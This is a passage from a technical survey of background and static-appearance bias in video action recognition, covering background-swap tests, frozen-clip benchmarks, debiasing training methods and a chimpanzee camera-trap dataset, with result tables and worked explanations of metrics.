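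### Checks against mimes and saliency maps

Chung and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on Mimetics, the collection of mimed actions, also tended to have higher swap human accuracy. Mimetics contains no inpainting or cut-out edges, so editing flaws are unlikely to explain why some classifiers do better than others on HAT.

They also compared HAT with the "pointing game", which scores saliency maps by how often their most strongly highlighted point lies on the person. For a TSN classifier, the score for each action correlated very closely (0.90) with how much of the frame the person filled, so the pointing game was mostly measuring the person's size. Even a randomly placed point would land on a large person more often than on a small one.

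Swap human accuracy had a weaker correlation (0.41) with the person's size. Some correlation is expected, because a larger person shows more detail and covers more of the misleading background.

### Objects left behind

HAT's segmentation separates people from everything else, including whatever they are holding. When it cuts out somebody drinking coffee, the mug remains in the background-only video, and the person pasted onto a new background lifts an empty hand.

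This is the most serious objection to HAT's numbers. The coffee, like a diver's body position, is part of what the label means, so the 70% background-only ratio combines background bias with a legitimate use of objects. Swap human accuracy has the opposite problem, because the person is pasted in without the object, which a fair test would keep. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that HAT treats objects this way, and they point out that cutting out a whole box around the person would keep the mug but also bring some of the old scenery.

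A classifier that did worse after the mug was removed would be responding as people do. *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) reports a test in which 18 people chose among ten descriptions of first-person videos. They were right 73.6% of the time on the original clips, 63.9% with the handled object removed and 70.5% with the hands removed.

The same-class swap can't separate the effect of the scenery from that of the mug. It removes the mug from the person's hand but usually adds another, because the new background also comes from a video of somebody drinking coffee. The 51.4 points for SlowFast therefore measure how much it depends on everything outside the person's outline, and the part due to scenery alone must be smaller.

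### Models that match images with text

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, December 2025) applied HAT to newer kinds of model. CLIP and SigLIP2 learn to match pictures with text, and they classify a picture by finding the label that matches it best. They take single images, so the researchers gave them the middle frame of each video. InternVL3, a video-language model, takes a video and a written question and writes an answer. The researchers compared these models with Slow-Only, an ordinary action classifier.

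InternVL3 chose among five labels: the person's action, the background's action and three others picked at random. The other models classified the videos both this way and with the usual 400 labels.

| Model | Labels | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% |
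| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% |

The scores depend heavily on the number of labels. Slow-Only named the person's action three times as often with five labels as with 400, although the classifier was the same. InternVL3's 45.7% therefore isn't comparable to the 16.8% average from 2022. Among the models that chose from five labels, InternVL3 had the least background bias, but even its larger version picked the background's action slightly more often than the person's.

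The larger version of InternVL3 has 78 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the smaller one has 8 billion. The larger one did better almost entirely because it chose the three random labels less often, 5.9% of the time compared with 10.9%. The background misled both versions equally often. Giving InternVL3 more frames raised swap human accuracy and lowered swap background error, so part of its lead over CLIP and SigLIP2 probably comes from seeing more than one frame.

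Zhou and colleagues also broke down CLIP's errors by background. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP gave that label to 89.1% of the videos, regardless of who was in the foreground. The figure was 75.4% for "decorating the christmas tree" and 70.4% for "cutting pineapple", but zero for "dancing ballet" and "playing clarinet". The researchers explain that bias is highest where the background is distinctive and nearly always accompanies the action. HAT also leaves the pineapple and the tree in the background, so in those videos CLIP's label named an object that was still visible.

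### Retraining and its cost

To reduce the bias, the same researchers trained several versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 50 of the Kinetics actions. One version received only the segmented person. Another had two branches, one for the segmented person and one for the full video, and summed their features partway through the network.

They also retrained each version with swapped videos added to the training set. They made these videos by pasting the people from the training videos onto unrelated photographs of places, which doubled the number of clips from 24,668 to 49,336.

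| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Swap human accuracy | Swap background error | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Two branches | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Slow-Only, retrained | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Two branches, retrained | 39.7% | 24.3% | 7.7% | 9.1% |

The person-only network behaved as expected for a classifier that can't see the background. It was about equally accurate on original and swapped videos, and it predicted the background's action 2.1% of the time, close to the 2% expected from guessing among 50 labels. But it also lost more than half its ordinary accuracy.

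Adding a second branch reduced the bias slightly and improved ordinary accuracy. Retraining on swapped videos reduced the bias much more, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points for Slow-Only and 12.4 for the two-branch network, as expected if the networks had been using the background to get some of their right answers. The effect was largest in a third design, which learned how much weight to give the person and the background. After retraining, its background error fell to 1.9% and its ordinary accuracy fell from 52.0% to 23.9%, apparently because it had learned to give the background almost no weight.

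These improvements may be inflated, because the swapped training and test videos both have cut-out edges and a network could learn to look for the cut-out figure. On Mimetics, whose videos have no such edges, the retrained two-branch network gained only 1.3 points, compared with 11.5 points in swap human accuracy.

*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information* trains a network, without edited videos, to keep its features independent of those from a second network that can't follow motion. It used 32 Kinetics actions for which frame order matters to people. Before this training, TimeSformer, a widely used action classifier, still had a background-only ratio of 77.0% on these actions, though the right label is easier to pick from the scenery when there are only 32 options. One version of the method raised swap human accuracy from 9.6% to 14.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.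 This trade-off seems hard to avoid on test videos where the scenery is usually enough to identify the action.

### Asking the model to ignore the background

Users can tell a video-language model to ignore the background. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, using the same five-label test. With a neutral question, the model named the person's action in 39.1% of the videos and the action that matched the background in 51.4%. When they asked it to focus on the person and ignore the surroundings, the figures were 40.9% and 47.0%.

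The researchers then had a larger model, GPT-4.1, write 20 prompts, giving it the scores for each one before it wrote the next. The best prompt told GPT-4o mini to ignore where the video takes place and judge only by the person's movements. With that prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 46.7% for the person and 41.6% for the background.

All 20 prompts gave nearly the same instruction, but ten produced a swap human accuracy between 39% and 41%, and the other ten between 45% and 47%. All eight prompts that began with "Ignore" or "Disregard" were in the higher-scoring group, while one that ended by forbidding the use of background information was among the worst. Prompting can evidently reduce the bias, but a user would have to measure the effect of each wording.

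### Scenes that suggest an action

Video-language models can also describe actions that nobody in the video performs. In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe one form of this error, action-scene hallucination, in which a model infers the action from the scene or the scene from the action. When shown an empty snowy mountain, existing models described a person skiing. They also said that people boxing in a library were in a boxing ring.

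To measure this, the researchers collected 1,320 real videos from YouTube, 719 showing an action in an unusual place and 601 showing a scene with no people. A language model that had not seen the videos suggested plausible but wrong labels. Each video-language model then had to answer "yes" to a question about the right label and "no" to one about the wrong label, and it got credit only if both answers were correct. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "yes" would score zero. Video-ChatGPT, a widely used model, averaged 9.0%.

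MASH-VLM introduces a model of the same name that separates information about appearance from information about change over time. The model converts each video into two groups of tokens, the units a language model processes, and prevents the groups from exchanging information directly. It also numbers the tokens so that both groups are equally close to the question, because language models may give more weight to nearer tokens. Separating the groups raised the average score from 42.1% to 45.4%, and the new numbering raised it to 57.9%. The best earlier model averaged 41.3%.

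Although MASH-VLM had the highest average, it scored only 38.4% on actions in unusual places, which is the situation that HAT's swaps create. Two earlier models scored 42.0% and 44.4%. MASH-VLM's lead came from recognising the unusual places themselves (80.3%) and recognising that empty scenes contained no action (54.9%).

Abdullah, Azad and Rawat found similar errors in newer models in *Learning to Deny* (2026). They collected real videos in which the people, objects and setting suggest an action that doesn't happen, such as someone holding a marker at a board without writing. Most of the 20 models they tested were over 90% accurate when the action did occur. When it didn't, making "None" the right answer, most scored between 20% and 35%, and the best reached 51.5%. People scored 86.6%, though on an easier task, because they only judged whether one named action was absent, while the models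 chose among 11 options. Models that write out their reasoning before answering mostly did worse than the others.

These videos keep the objects as well as the scenery, so they don't show which of the two misleads the models. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately, mostly with yes-or-no questions about actions that were absent from the video. All ten models were worse at rejecting an action when an object suggested it than when the scene did. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 50.5% with objects and 61.3% with scenes, compared with 50% for guessing. This agrees with the large drop between same-class and close backgrounds in HAT.

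Chen and colleagues also sorted the absent actions by how often they occur in the scene shown. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly answered that the video showed the action 11% of the time for the least typical actions and 52% for the most typical. Some of that rise may have little to do with the scene, because among the actions most common in a scene, the model made more errors on those common everywhere, such as picking something up, than on those specific to the place.

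*CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite edit to HAT's, keeping the scene and changing the action. It generates several three-second clips from one starting frame, each showing a different action. A model shown one clip and asked to choose among those actions can't use the setting to find the answer, since all the clips share it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 68.6% of the time and InternVL3-9B 65.3%. Human reviewers judged 87.8% of a sample of the test items to be correctly labelled, so faulty clips account for some of the errors but probably not most.

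Training on such clips raised the two scores to 71.2% and 79.6%. Training the models only to prefer right answers over wrong ones for a single clip gave 70.8% and 78.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on comparing clips. Poppi and colleagues add that the models may have learned to use traces left by the video generator.

More detailed training captions can make the problem worse. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) found that models trained on such captions wrote longer descriptions that got the surroundings right but included actions absent from the video. To counter this, they inserted each training clip at a random point among unrelated background clips and kept the original caption, so that the model had to find the action first. Together with other changes to the training, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on a test of fine-grained motion by 3.0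 points. Unlike HAT's swaps, however, this method leaves each clip's own scenery and objects in place, so a model can still learn to recognise cooking from the kitchen.

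## Telling a person's appearance apart from the person's motion

Swapping the background leaves the person's clothes and equipment in the video. A swimsuit suggests swimming against any background, and a guitar in someone's hands suggests guitar playing even if the person isn't playing it. A classifier that relies on these cues can therefore do well on background swaps such as HAT's without recognising the person's motion.

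These static cues are harder to edit than scenery. A person and the scenery behind them occupy different pixels, so software can replace one and keep the other, but a swimsuit and the movement of the body inside it share the same pixels. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2023), Li, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that built Diving48, instead kept the person's appearance, removed the motion, and compared the classifier's predictions before and after.

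### Three edits

Their first edit, SCUBA, keeps the moving person and replaces everything else with one still picture. Each frame *t* of the new video is

new frame(t) = mask(t) × original frame(t) + (1 − mask(t)) × background

The mask is 1 at every pixel on the person and 0 everywhere else, so a pixel on the swimmer's arm keeps its colour and a pixel of pool water takes its colour from the new picture. The mask follows the person from frame to frame, while the new background stays still. Li and colleagues used three kinds of background: photographs of places, computer-generated paintings of places, and random coloured stripes.

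The second edit, SCUFO, repeats one randomly chosen frame of a SCUBA video for the length of the clip. The clothes, the equipment and the posture remain, but nothing moves. If a classifier still gives the right label, it must have used the person's appearance or been right by chance.

For the third, they took a SCUBA video with a striped background and added a motionless person cut from a video of a different action. In one example, somebody swings a golf club beside a motionless tennis player, and the correct label is still the golfer's action.

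Each SCUFO clip has a moving twin, so Li and colleagues could score them in pairs:

contrasted accuracy = share of pairs in which the classifier is right on the SCUBA clip and wrong on its frozen twin

Pairing the clips adds information that the two average accuracies don't contain. Suppose a classifier is right on 40% of the SCUBA clips and 20% of the SCUFO clips. Its contrasted accuracy is 20% if it is also right on the moving version of every frozen clip it recognises, and 40% if it is never right on both versions of a clip.

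A frozen clip is still an imperfect test of spurious features. It shows posture as well as clothing, and posture can be part of what the label means, as in diving. A frozen clip is also out-of-distribution, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, so some answers that the classifier stops giving when the clip is frozen may have depended on appearance after all.

### Checking the edited videos

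Li and colleagues checked the edits in two ways. First, they showed paid online workers a SCUBA video with a label and asked whether the moving parts showed that action. Three workers judged each video, and the majority decided. The workers recognised the action in 96.15% of the UCF101 videos, 86.33% of the HMDB51 videos (a set of 51 actions from films and the web) and 85.19% of the Kinetics-400 videos. Confirming a label is much easier than choosing one of 400, but the workers couldn't just answer "yes" every time, because half the questions paired a video with a wrong label. Li and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who was less than 90% accurate on edited videos with wrong labels.

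The second check tested whether the old scenery was gone. They trained a classifier on scene features, as in the measure of scene bias, and ran it on the edited videos. Its accuracy fell by a factor of 6 to 8 on Kinetics-400, 6 to 12 on HMDB51 and 20 to 52 on UCF101, depending on the kind of background, so scene features had more or less stopped predicting the label. The result looks strongest for UCF101, but that was the only version later found to have a serious fault.

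### What survives freezing

For example, after ordinary training on Kinetics-400, Swin-T, the small version of a widely used video network, was right on 73.95% of normal videos and 41.74% of SCUBA videos. Its contrasted accuracy was 25.93%, so it was right on both a SCUBA video and its frozen version in 41.74 − 25.93 = 15.81% of cases. About 38% of its correct SCUBA answers therefore stayed correct when the video was frozen.

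The supplement to *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* gives results for three stronger classifiers. VideoMAE learned from video by filling in hidden patches, while X-CLIP and UniformerV2 build on networks trained to match images with text. The last column of the table below shows the same calculation for each row.

| Classifier | Ordinary videos | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy | Correct SCUBA answers that survive freezing |
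|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 73.95% | 41.74% | 18.17% | 25.93% | 38% |
| Swin-T with FAME | 73.81% | 48.79% | 21.27% | 30.03% | 38% |
| Swin-T with StillMix | 73.86% | 44.10% | 5.51% | 39.41% | 11% |
| VideoMAE | 80.00% | 52.45% | 24.68% | 29.76% | 43% |
| X-CLIP | 84.13% | 56.11% | 33.47% | 25.34% | 55% |
| UniformerV2 | 87.84% | 68.45% | 43.98% | 26.97% | 61% |

FAME is a training method that counters background bias. It cuts the moving foreground out of each training clip and pastes it onto other backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label. FAME raised accuracy on SCUBA by 7.05 points, but 2.95 of those points came from videos that the network could also label when they were frozen. Accuracy on SCUFO also rose, from 18.17% to 21.27%. FAME made the network rely more on the person, but not specifically on the person's motion. This is expected, because clothes and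 equipment are pasted onto each new background along with the person, so they predict the label as well as before.

UniformerV2 beat plain Swin-T by nearly 27 points on SCUBA but by only one point on contrasted accuracy. Judged by background replacement alone, it would seem far less biased than Swin-T. Li and colleagues attribute its high SCUFO score to its starting point, a network trained only on still images. The ability to recognize an action from a single frame isn't a defect in itself, and some of it must come from recognizing posture. But the one-point gap shows that almost none of UniformerV2's advantage over Swin-T depended on motion.

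The videos with a frozen second person give more direct evidence, because they contain both motion and misleading appearance. Adding the frozen person lowered Swin-T's accuracy on SCUBA videos with stripes from 44.75% to 25.25%. Part of that drop may come from clutter, and there was no control edit that added, say, a motionless piece of furniture. But when Li and colleagues restricted the choice to the two actions on screen, Swin-T predicted the frozen person's action in 27% of the videos, compared with 26% with FAME and 14% with StillMix.

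### Training with still frames mixed in

StillMix is the training method that Li and colleagues propose. It has three steps:

1. Train a separate network to name the action from a single frame. It can't see motion, so it learns which static cues go with which labels.
2. Collect the frames on which this network is most confident.
3. Blend some of the training clips with one of these frames, repeated for the length of the clip, and keep the clip's own label.

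The blending formula is

new clip = λ × clip + (1 − λ) × repeated frame

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. For Swin-T on Kinetics-400, about a quarter of the training clips went through this step, and the still frame got three quarters of the weight on average. The network might see a swimmer through the ghostly image of a guitarist, with the label "swimming". Next time the guitarist might lie over a clip of somebody ironing. A guitar that doesn't move then says little about the label, whereas the movement in the clip remains reliable. Nobody has to list the misleading cues or cut them out, so the method can act on clothing as well as scenery.

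StillMix cut Swin-T's SCUFO accuracy from 18.17% to 5.51% and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary videos. Keeping the label fixed was essential. TSM, another action classifier, reached a contrasted accuracy of 33.14% on HMDB51 with the clip's own label, but only 5.06% when the label was blended in the same proportions as the pictures. Selecting confident frames mattered less, since frames chosen at random still gave 31.21%.

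StillMix raised accuracy on SCUBA by only 2.36 points, so its 13-point rise in contrasted accuracy came much more from removing correct answers on frozen clips than from adding them on moving ones. On ARAS, a set of real videos showing actions in rare places, it raised accuracy from 60.17% to 62.49%. That gain is also small by comparison, although ARAS tests unusual scenery and not unusual clothing.

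*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* objects in general to training a network on altered frames, because the network then has to work on unaltered ones. For StillMix, at least, this mismatch did not visibly hurt performance on ordinary test videos.

### Training against frozen clips

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, made the frozen clip part of the training itself. Their method gives the network each training clip together with a copy in which one frame repeats, and minimises

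error on the clip − error on the frozen copy − a × entropy on the frozen copy + b × sensitivity to the frozen copy

The first two terms reward the network for classifying the moving clip correctly and the frozen one incorrectly. The entropy term rewards it for spreading its prediction over all actions when nothing moves. The last term penalises predictions that change sharply with small changes to the frozen copy, which keeps training stable.

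The entropy term is there because the first two terms have a trivial solution. A network can learn every static cue, use these cues to identify the right label for a frozen clip, and then confidently give a wrong one. Fioresi and colleagues report that this happened when they used only the first two terms. The row "first two terms only" in the table below shows the result for Swin-T on HMDB51.

| Training | Ordinary videos | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy | Frozen second person |
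|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.92% | 43.93% | 20.46% | 27.84% | 36.58% |
| FAME | 73.79% | 51.40% | 26.92% | 29.66% | 39.61% |
| StillMix | 74.82% | 51.81% | 13.39% | 40.28% | 47.38% |
| ALBAR, first two terms only | 72.61% | 42.29% | 0.00% | 42.29% | 32.77% |
| ALBAR | 72.81% | 53.53% | 1.50% | 53.22% | 48.13% |
| ALBAR and StillMix | 74.31% | 54.24% | 1.35% | 53.68% | 47.07% |

Training with only the first two terms raised contrasted accuracy by more than 14 points over ordinary training, but the network did worse on SCUBA and on clips with a frozen second person. It had learned to fail on frozen clips, which is enough to raise contrasted accuracy. The metric is therefore hard to interpret for any network trained on frozen clips.

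The same doubt applies, less severely, to the full method. ALBAR's contrasted accuracy was 12.94 points above StillMix's, which Fioresi and colleagues present as a large advance. Only 1.72 of those points reflect better performance on moving people. The rest come from fewer correct answers on frozen clips, which ALBAR is trained to produce. A network could, for example, learn to spread its prediction evenly when nothing moves and still use the swimsuit whenever something does. That rule would not work on the test with a frozen second person, because the other person is moving. On that test, ALBAR led StillMix by only 0.75 points, less than the variation between StillMix's training runs.

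ALBAR improved on ordinary training by 9.6 points on SCUBA and by 11.6 points with the frozen second person, so it wasn't merely learning to detect stillness. On real videos in rare places, the improvement was again small, from 57.57% to 59.79%. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes static information is never useful, which is too strong an assumption for actions that people can recognise from a posture.

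### Background inside the box

Fioresi and colleagues also found that the UCF101 version of SCUBA had left in some of the original background. Li and colleagues had used hand-drawn masks of each body for HMDB51 and segmentation software for Kinetics-400, but for UCF101 they used hand-drawn rectangles from an earlier competition. The mask in the compositing formula was therefore 1 everywhere inside the rectangle, including the gaps around the person, so a skier placed on a striped background was still surrounded by a rectangle of snow.

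Li and colleagues' supplement mentions that the UCF101 clips contain some useful background, and suggests that this is why using less StillMix worked best there. But neither of their checks could have revealed this background. The scene features came from whole frames, in which the new background probably outweighed a strip of snow. And the snow could only have helped the human viewers, who did best on UCF101.

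To repair the test, Fioresi and colleagues used a segmentation program to trace the person in each frame, starting from the same boxes, and checked every video by hand. They then rebuilt SCUBA and SCUFO with the tighter masks. The table compares Swin-T's scores on the original and rebuilt versions.

| Training | SCUBA, boxes | SCUBA, tight masks | Contrasted, boxes | Contrasted, tight masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
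| Ordinary | 42.31% | 18.78% | 36.82% | 17.53% |
| StillMix | 58.22% | 24.68% | 54.90% | 24.40% |
| ALBAR | 48.03% | 26.25% | 47.88% | 26.23% |
| ALBAR and StillMix | 57.63% | 31.17% | 57.58% | 31.14% |

All the scores roughly halved, and the ranking changed. StillMix had been 7 points ahead of ALBAR in contrasted accuracy and was now almost 2 points behind. If ALBAR makes a network ignore the surroundings, the old test would have put ALBAR at a disadvantage, because the remaining snow helped the other methods.

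The leak probably doesn't account for the whole drop. A box around a golfer also contains the club, while a tight outline of the body may leave the club out, as HAT does with a coffee mug. The 96.15% human score comes from the version with boxes, so it isn't clear how well people recognise the actions in the repaired one. Fioresi and colleagues also appear to have retrained the networks, since the accuracies on ordinary videos differ slightly between the two versions.

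Earlier comparisons on the UCF101 version are therefore unreliable, including some that don't involve ALBAR. ActorCutMix, a training method that uses boxes to locate people and move them to new backgrounds, scored 58.61% on UCF101-SCUBA, against 40.90% for FAME. On Kinetics-400, where the test used no boxes, FAME was ahead by 3 points. ActorCutMix may have scored so well on UCF101 partly because its training clips looked like the test clips. The HMDB51 and Kinetics-400 scores don't have this problem.

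### Motion without appearance

SCUFO removes the motion and keeps the appearance. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) did the reverse. They measured the optical flow in a real video and shifted a frame of random coloured dots along with that flow, frame after frame, filling any gaps with dots from the original noise. Each frame looks like random noise on its own, but a person doing push-ups becomes visible when the video plays.

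How the dots are shifted matters, because blending neighbouring dots can leave a faint outline of the person in single frames. To check that no such outline remained, Ilic and colleagues trained a network on individual frames from UCF101 and its noise version. Its accuracy was 65.6% on the ordinary frames and 1.1% on the noise, which is about chance level for 101 actions. It reached 29.4% on pictures of the optical flow, because flow shows the outline of whatever moves, though not its colour or texture.

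Ten volunteers then watched videos of five exercises that are hard to tell apart in a single frame: push-ups, pull-ups, lunges, jumping jacks and swings. After seeing four labelled examples of each exercise in each format, they were right on 98.9% of the ordinary videos and 89.8% of the noise videos. The networks received full training on noise videos, but the best of the 11 existing designs reached only 71.5%. MViT scored 95.1% on the ordinary videos but 22.2% on the noise videos, where guessing would give 20%. Across all 101 actions, the networks were about 30 points less accurate on noise than on ordinary video.

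Ilic and colleagues then built a network with two branches, one for ordinary frames and one for optical flow. It reached 90.8% on the noise videos of the five exercises, matching the volunteers, and 99.4% on the ordinary videos. When they fed ordinary frames to both branches, accuracy on the noise videos of the 101 actions fell by 30.7 points, so the extra branch alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the test favours this design because the noise videos are made from optical flow, which a network that computes optical flow can recover almost exactly.

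These networks were trained on noise videos, so their scores measure how well each design can learn from motion, not how much a classifier trained on ordinary videos uses it. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, avoided this problem by training people and networks only on ordinary videos. On the same five exercises, 22 participants correctly identified 84.0% of the noise videos. SlowFast scored 30.5% and TimeSformer 24.0%, though both scored above 90% on ordinary videos. The two-branch design from 2022 scored 52.4%, and a new one that also filters out incoherent motion scored 68.4%.

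Kumar and Giese also point out that the noise videos still reveal some of the person's shape. If the camera is still, the dots behind the person don't move, and the body's outline emerges as the clip plays. They made a second set from sparse dots that keep vanishing and reappearing elsewhere, which breaks up the still background. People's accuracy fell only to 78.7%, so they didn't depend much on the outline.

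SlowFast's failure is harder to interpret than the participants' success. Its training data contains nothing like dense noise, so it may use motion in normal footage and still be unable to detect it in the noise videos. A version of the new network that receives only optical flow lost just 9 points between ordinary and noise videos, presumably because the flow looks much the same in both. The noise test therefore can't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on a swimsuit when the video also shows the swimmer moving. The frozen second person tests this more directly.

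Video-language models have the same difficulty with noise. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) hid words, objects and scenes in moving noise. People identified 98% of them, but every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored zero. These models usually receive only a sample of a video's frames, and skipping frames can destroy this kind of motion.

Models can learn to use motion in more ordinary footage. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) trains video-language models on questions about movement, such as changes in playback speed, and reports average scores of about 95% on new test sets, compared with 44% to 56% for other openly available models. Showing only the middle frame of each clip, repeated, lowered two of the trained models' scores to about 38%, so most of their correct answers required motion.

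## Chimpanzee videos filmed with and without the animal

Software that removes a person from a video leaves traces, such as a grey box or a patch of invented scenery. A fixed camera can avoid this by filming the same place when nobody is there. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,070 pairs of 15-second clips from 389 camera locations in six African countries. The clips come from camera traps, which start recording when something moves in front of them. One clip in each pair shows a wild chimpanzee, and the other shows the same place without one.

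Conservationists want to classify such footage automatically because changes in behaviour can be an early sign that a population is in trouble. Volunteers on a public website labelled the behaviours in the clips, and the researchers grouped these into 14 classes, including climbing, feeding, travel and tool use. A clip can have several labels, and each label applies to the whole clip.

### What a real pair avoids

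For comparison, Brookes and colleagues also made synthetic empty clips. They used segmentation software to trace the chimpanzee and filled its outline with the average colour of the frame. The flat patch keeps the animal's shape and movement, so a patch rising up a trunk still shows that the animal was climbing. They call this "a residual activity signal" in their conference poster.

Two studies of still images found related problems. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal what it covers, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that some classifiers seemed to base their predictions on the masking pattern instead of the visible part of the picture.

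The leak seems to be small in the chimpanzee data. All three networks that Brookes and colleagues tested scored slightly higher after training on synthetic empty clips than on real ones, by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Either the silhouette or the scenery could explain this, because a synthetic clip has exactly the same light and weather as the original. Most of the real pairs were filmed within an hour of each other, long enough for shadows to move. A real pair therefore isn't a perfect counterfactual edit either, but its flaws are ordinary changes in the scene, which would be normal input for any classifier.

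### Two splits and one score

Brookes and colleagues divided the clips into training and test sets in two ways. In the first, the same camera locations appear in both sets, so a trail or termite mound from the training clips can reappear in the test clips. In the second, every test location is new. The mix of behaviours is about the same in both.

The results are mean average precisions, in percent, which measure how well a classifier ranks clips. Suppose that four of ten clips show climbing, and a classifier ranks them first, third, fourth and fifth for that behaviour. Precision at each position in the ranking is the share of clips up to that point that show climbing. At the four climbing clips it is 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the average of these, 0.80, is the average precision for climbing. The mean average precision is the mean of this value over all 14 behaviours. A random ranking has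 an average precision roughly equal to the share of clips that show the behaviour, which is low for rare behaviours.

### Training on empty scenes

To find out how much the background reveals, Brookes and colleagues gave each empty clip the labels of its partner. They trained networks on the empty clips alone, then tested them on clips with chimpanzees. A baseline shows how well guessing works using only the frequency of each behaviour, without any video.

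| Network | Training clips | Shared locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-vision baseline | none | 14.73 | 14.87 |
| 2D ResNet-50 | with chimpanzees | 41.28 | 18.08 |
| 2D ResNet-50 | empty | 30.03 | 18.27 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | with chimpanzees | 49.32 | 30.89 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | empty | 31.72 | 21.38 |
| MViT-V2 | with chimpanzees | 51.54 | 35.29 |
| MViT-V2 | empty | 32.74 | 24.00 |

The 2D ResNet-50 processes frames separately, while the 3D version processes a block of frames together. MViT-V2 is a transformer, the type of network most language models use.

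For the 3D ResNet-50, the background accounted for a smaller share of the gain over the no-vision baseline at new locations (41%) than at shared ones (49%). At shared locations, training on empty scenes gained 17.0 points over that baseline, compared with 34.6 for training on full clips. At new locations, the gains were 6.5 and 16.0 points. The background-only ratio, which HAT also uses, is instead higher at new locations (0.69) than at shared ones (0.64) because it includes points that the no-vision baseline also gets.

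These scores measure what information is available in the background, not what a network trained on full clips uses. The score of the 3D ResNet-50 trained on full clips fell from 49.32 to 30.89 at new locations, which suggests that it did use familiar scenery, but clips from new cameras also differ in light, viewing distance and probably the chimpanzees they show.

The pairs allow a more direct test, which is to give the network trained on full clips the empty version of each test clip. Brookes and colleagues instead tested every network on clips with animals. Their conference slides include one example, a clip labelled "travel" and "climbing", which scored 98% and 83% in its original form and 81% and 63% with the background alone. If one network produced both sets of scores, it predicted climbing with no chimpanzee present, but the slides don't show whether one did.

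Brookes and colleagues also conclude that MViT-V2 relies less on backgrounds than the ResNets do. They base this mainly on micro average precision, which gives common behaviours more weight because it pools all behaviours into one ranking. On that measure, the background-only ratio at new locations was 0.71 for MViT-V2 and 0.84 for the 3D ResNet-50. On mean average precision, the ratios were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.69. Each ratio compares two separately trained networks, so it measures how much information is available in the backgrounds, not how much a model relies on them.

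### Adding empty frames during training

A camera trap may keep filming after the chimpanzee has left, so a clip labelled "climbing" may be mostly forest. To measure how this affects learning, Brookes and colleagues added empty frames from the partner clip to the end of each training clip, kept the label, and drew a random run of 16 frames from the result. When empty frames outnumber original ones 32 to 1, about 97% of these runs contain no original frames.

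The experiment added empty frames to the training clips, so it measures how they change what a network learns, not how an already trained classifier reacts to them. With heavy padding, scores inevitably fell towards those of networks trained only on empty scenes, so the results with light padding are more informative. Adding as many empty frames as original ones lowered MViT-V2's micro average precision by 0.4 points at shared locations and by 6.4 points at new ones.

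Both versions of MViT-V2 lost the same proportion of animal footage, so that loss alone doesn't easily explain the gap. A plausible reason is that the network learned more about each location's scenery from the padded clips, which helped when it saw the same location again but was little use elsewhere. The 3D ResNet-50, by contrast, behaved much the same on both splits. According to an earlier version of the paper, padding can also make a sitting chimpanzee vanish from one frame to the next, which may itself affect learning.

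### Subtracting the background inside the network

Brookes and colleagues then used the empty clips to improve recognition. In training, one network processes both clips of a pair and converts each into a list of numbers, its features. The classifier at the end receives

features of the chimpanzee clip − w × features of the empty clip

where w starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of training. Suppose that one feature responds to tree trunks and has the value 3 in both clips. At the start, the classifier receives 3 − 3 = 0 and can't use the trunk to predict climbing. A feature with the value 2 for the chimpanzee's raised arms and 0 in the empty clip comes through unchanged. As w falls, the trunk gradually returns, but by then the network has had to learn from the animal. Because w ends at 0, the finished network doesn't need an empty clip.

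With w falling steadily, mean average precision at new locations rose from 30.89 to 36.31 for the 3D ResNet-50 and from 35.29 to 39.04 for MViT-V2. The gains at shared locations were smaller, at 3.5 and 2.3 points. The method didn't help the 2D ResNet-50, but subtracting the pixels of the empty clip instead raised that network's precision at new locations from 18.08 to 25.84. Pixel subtraction made the other two networks worse.

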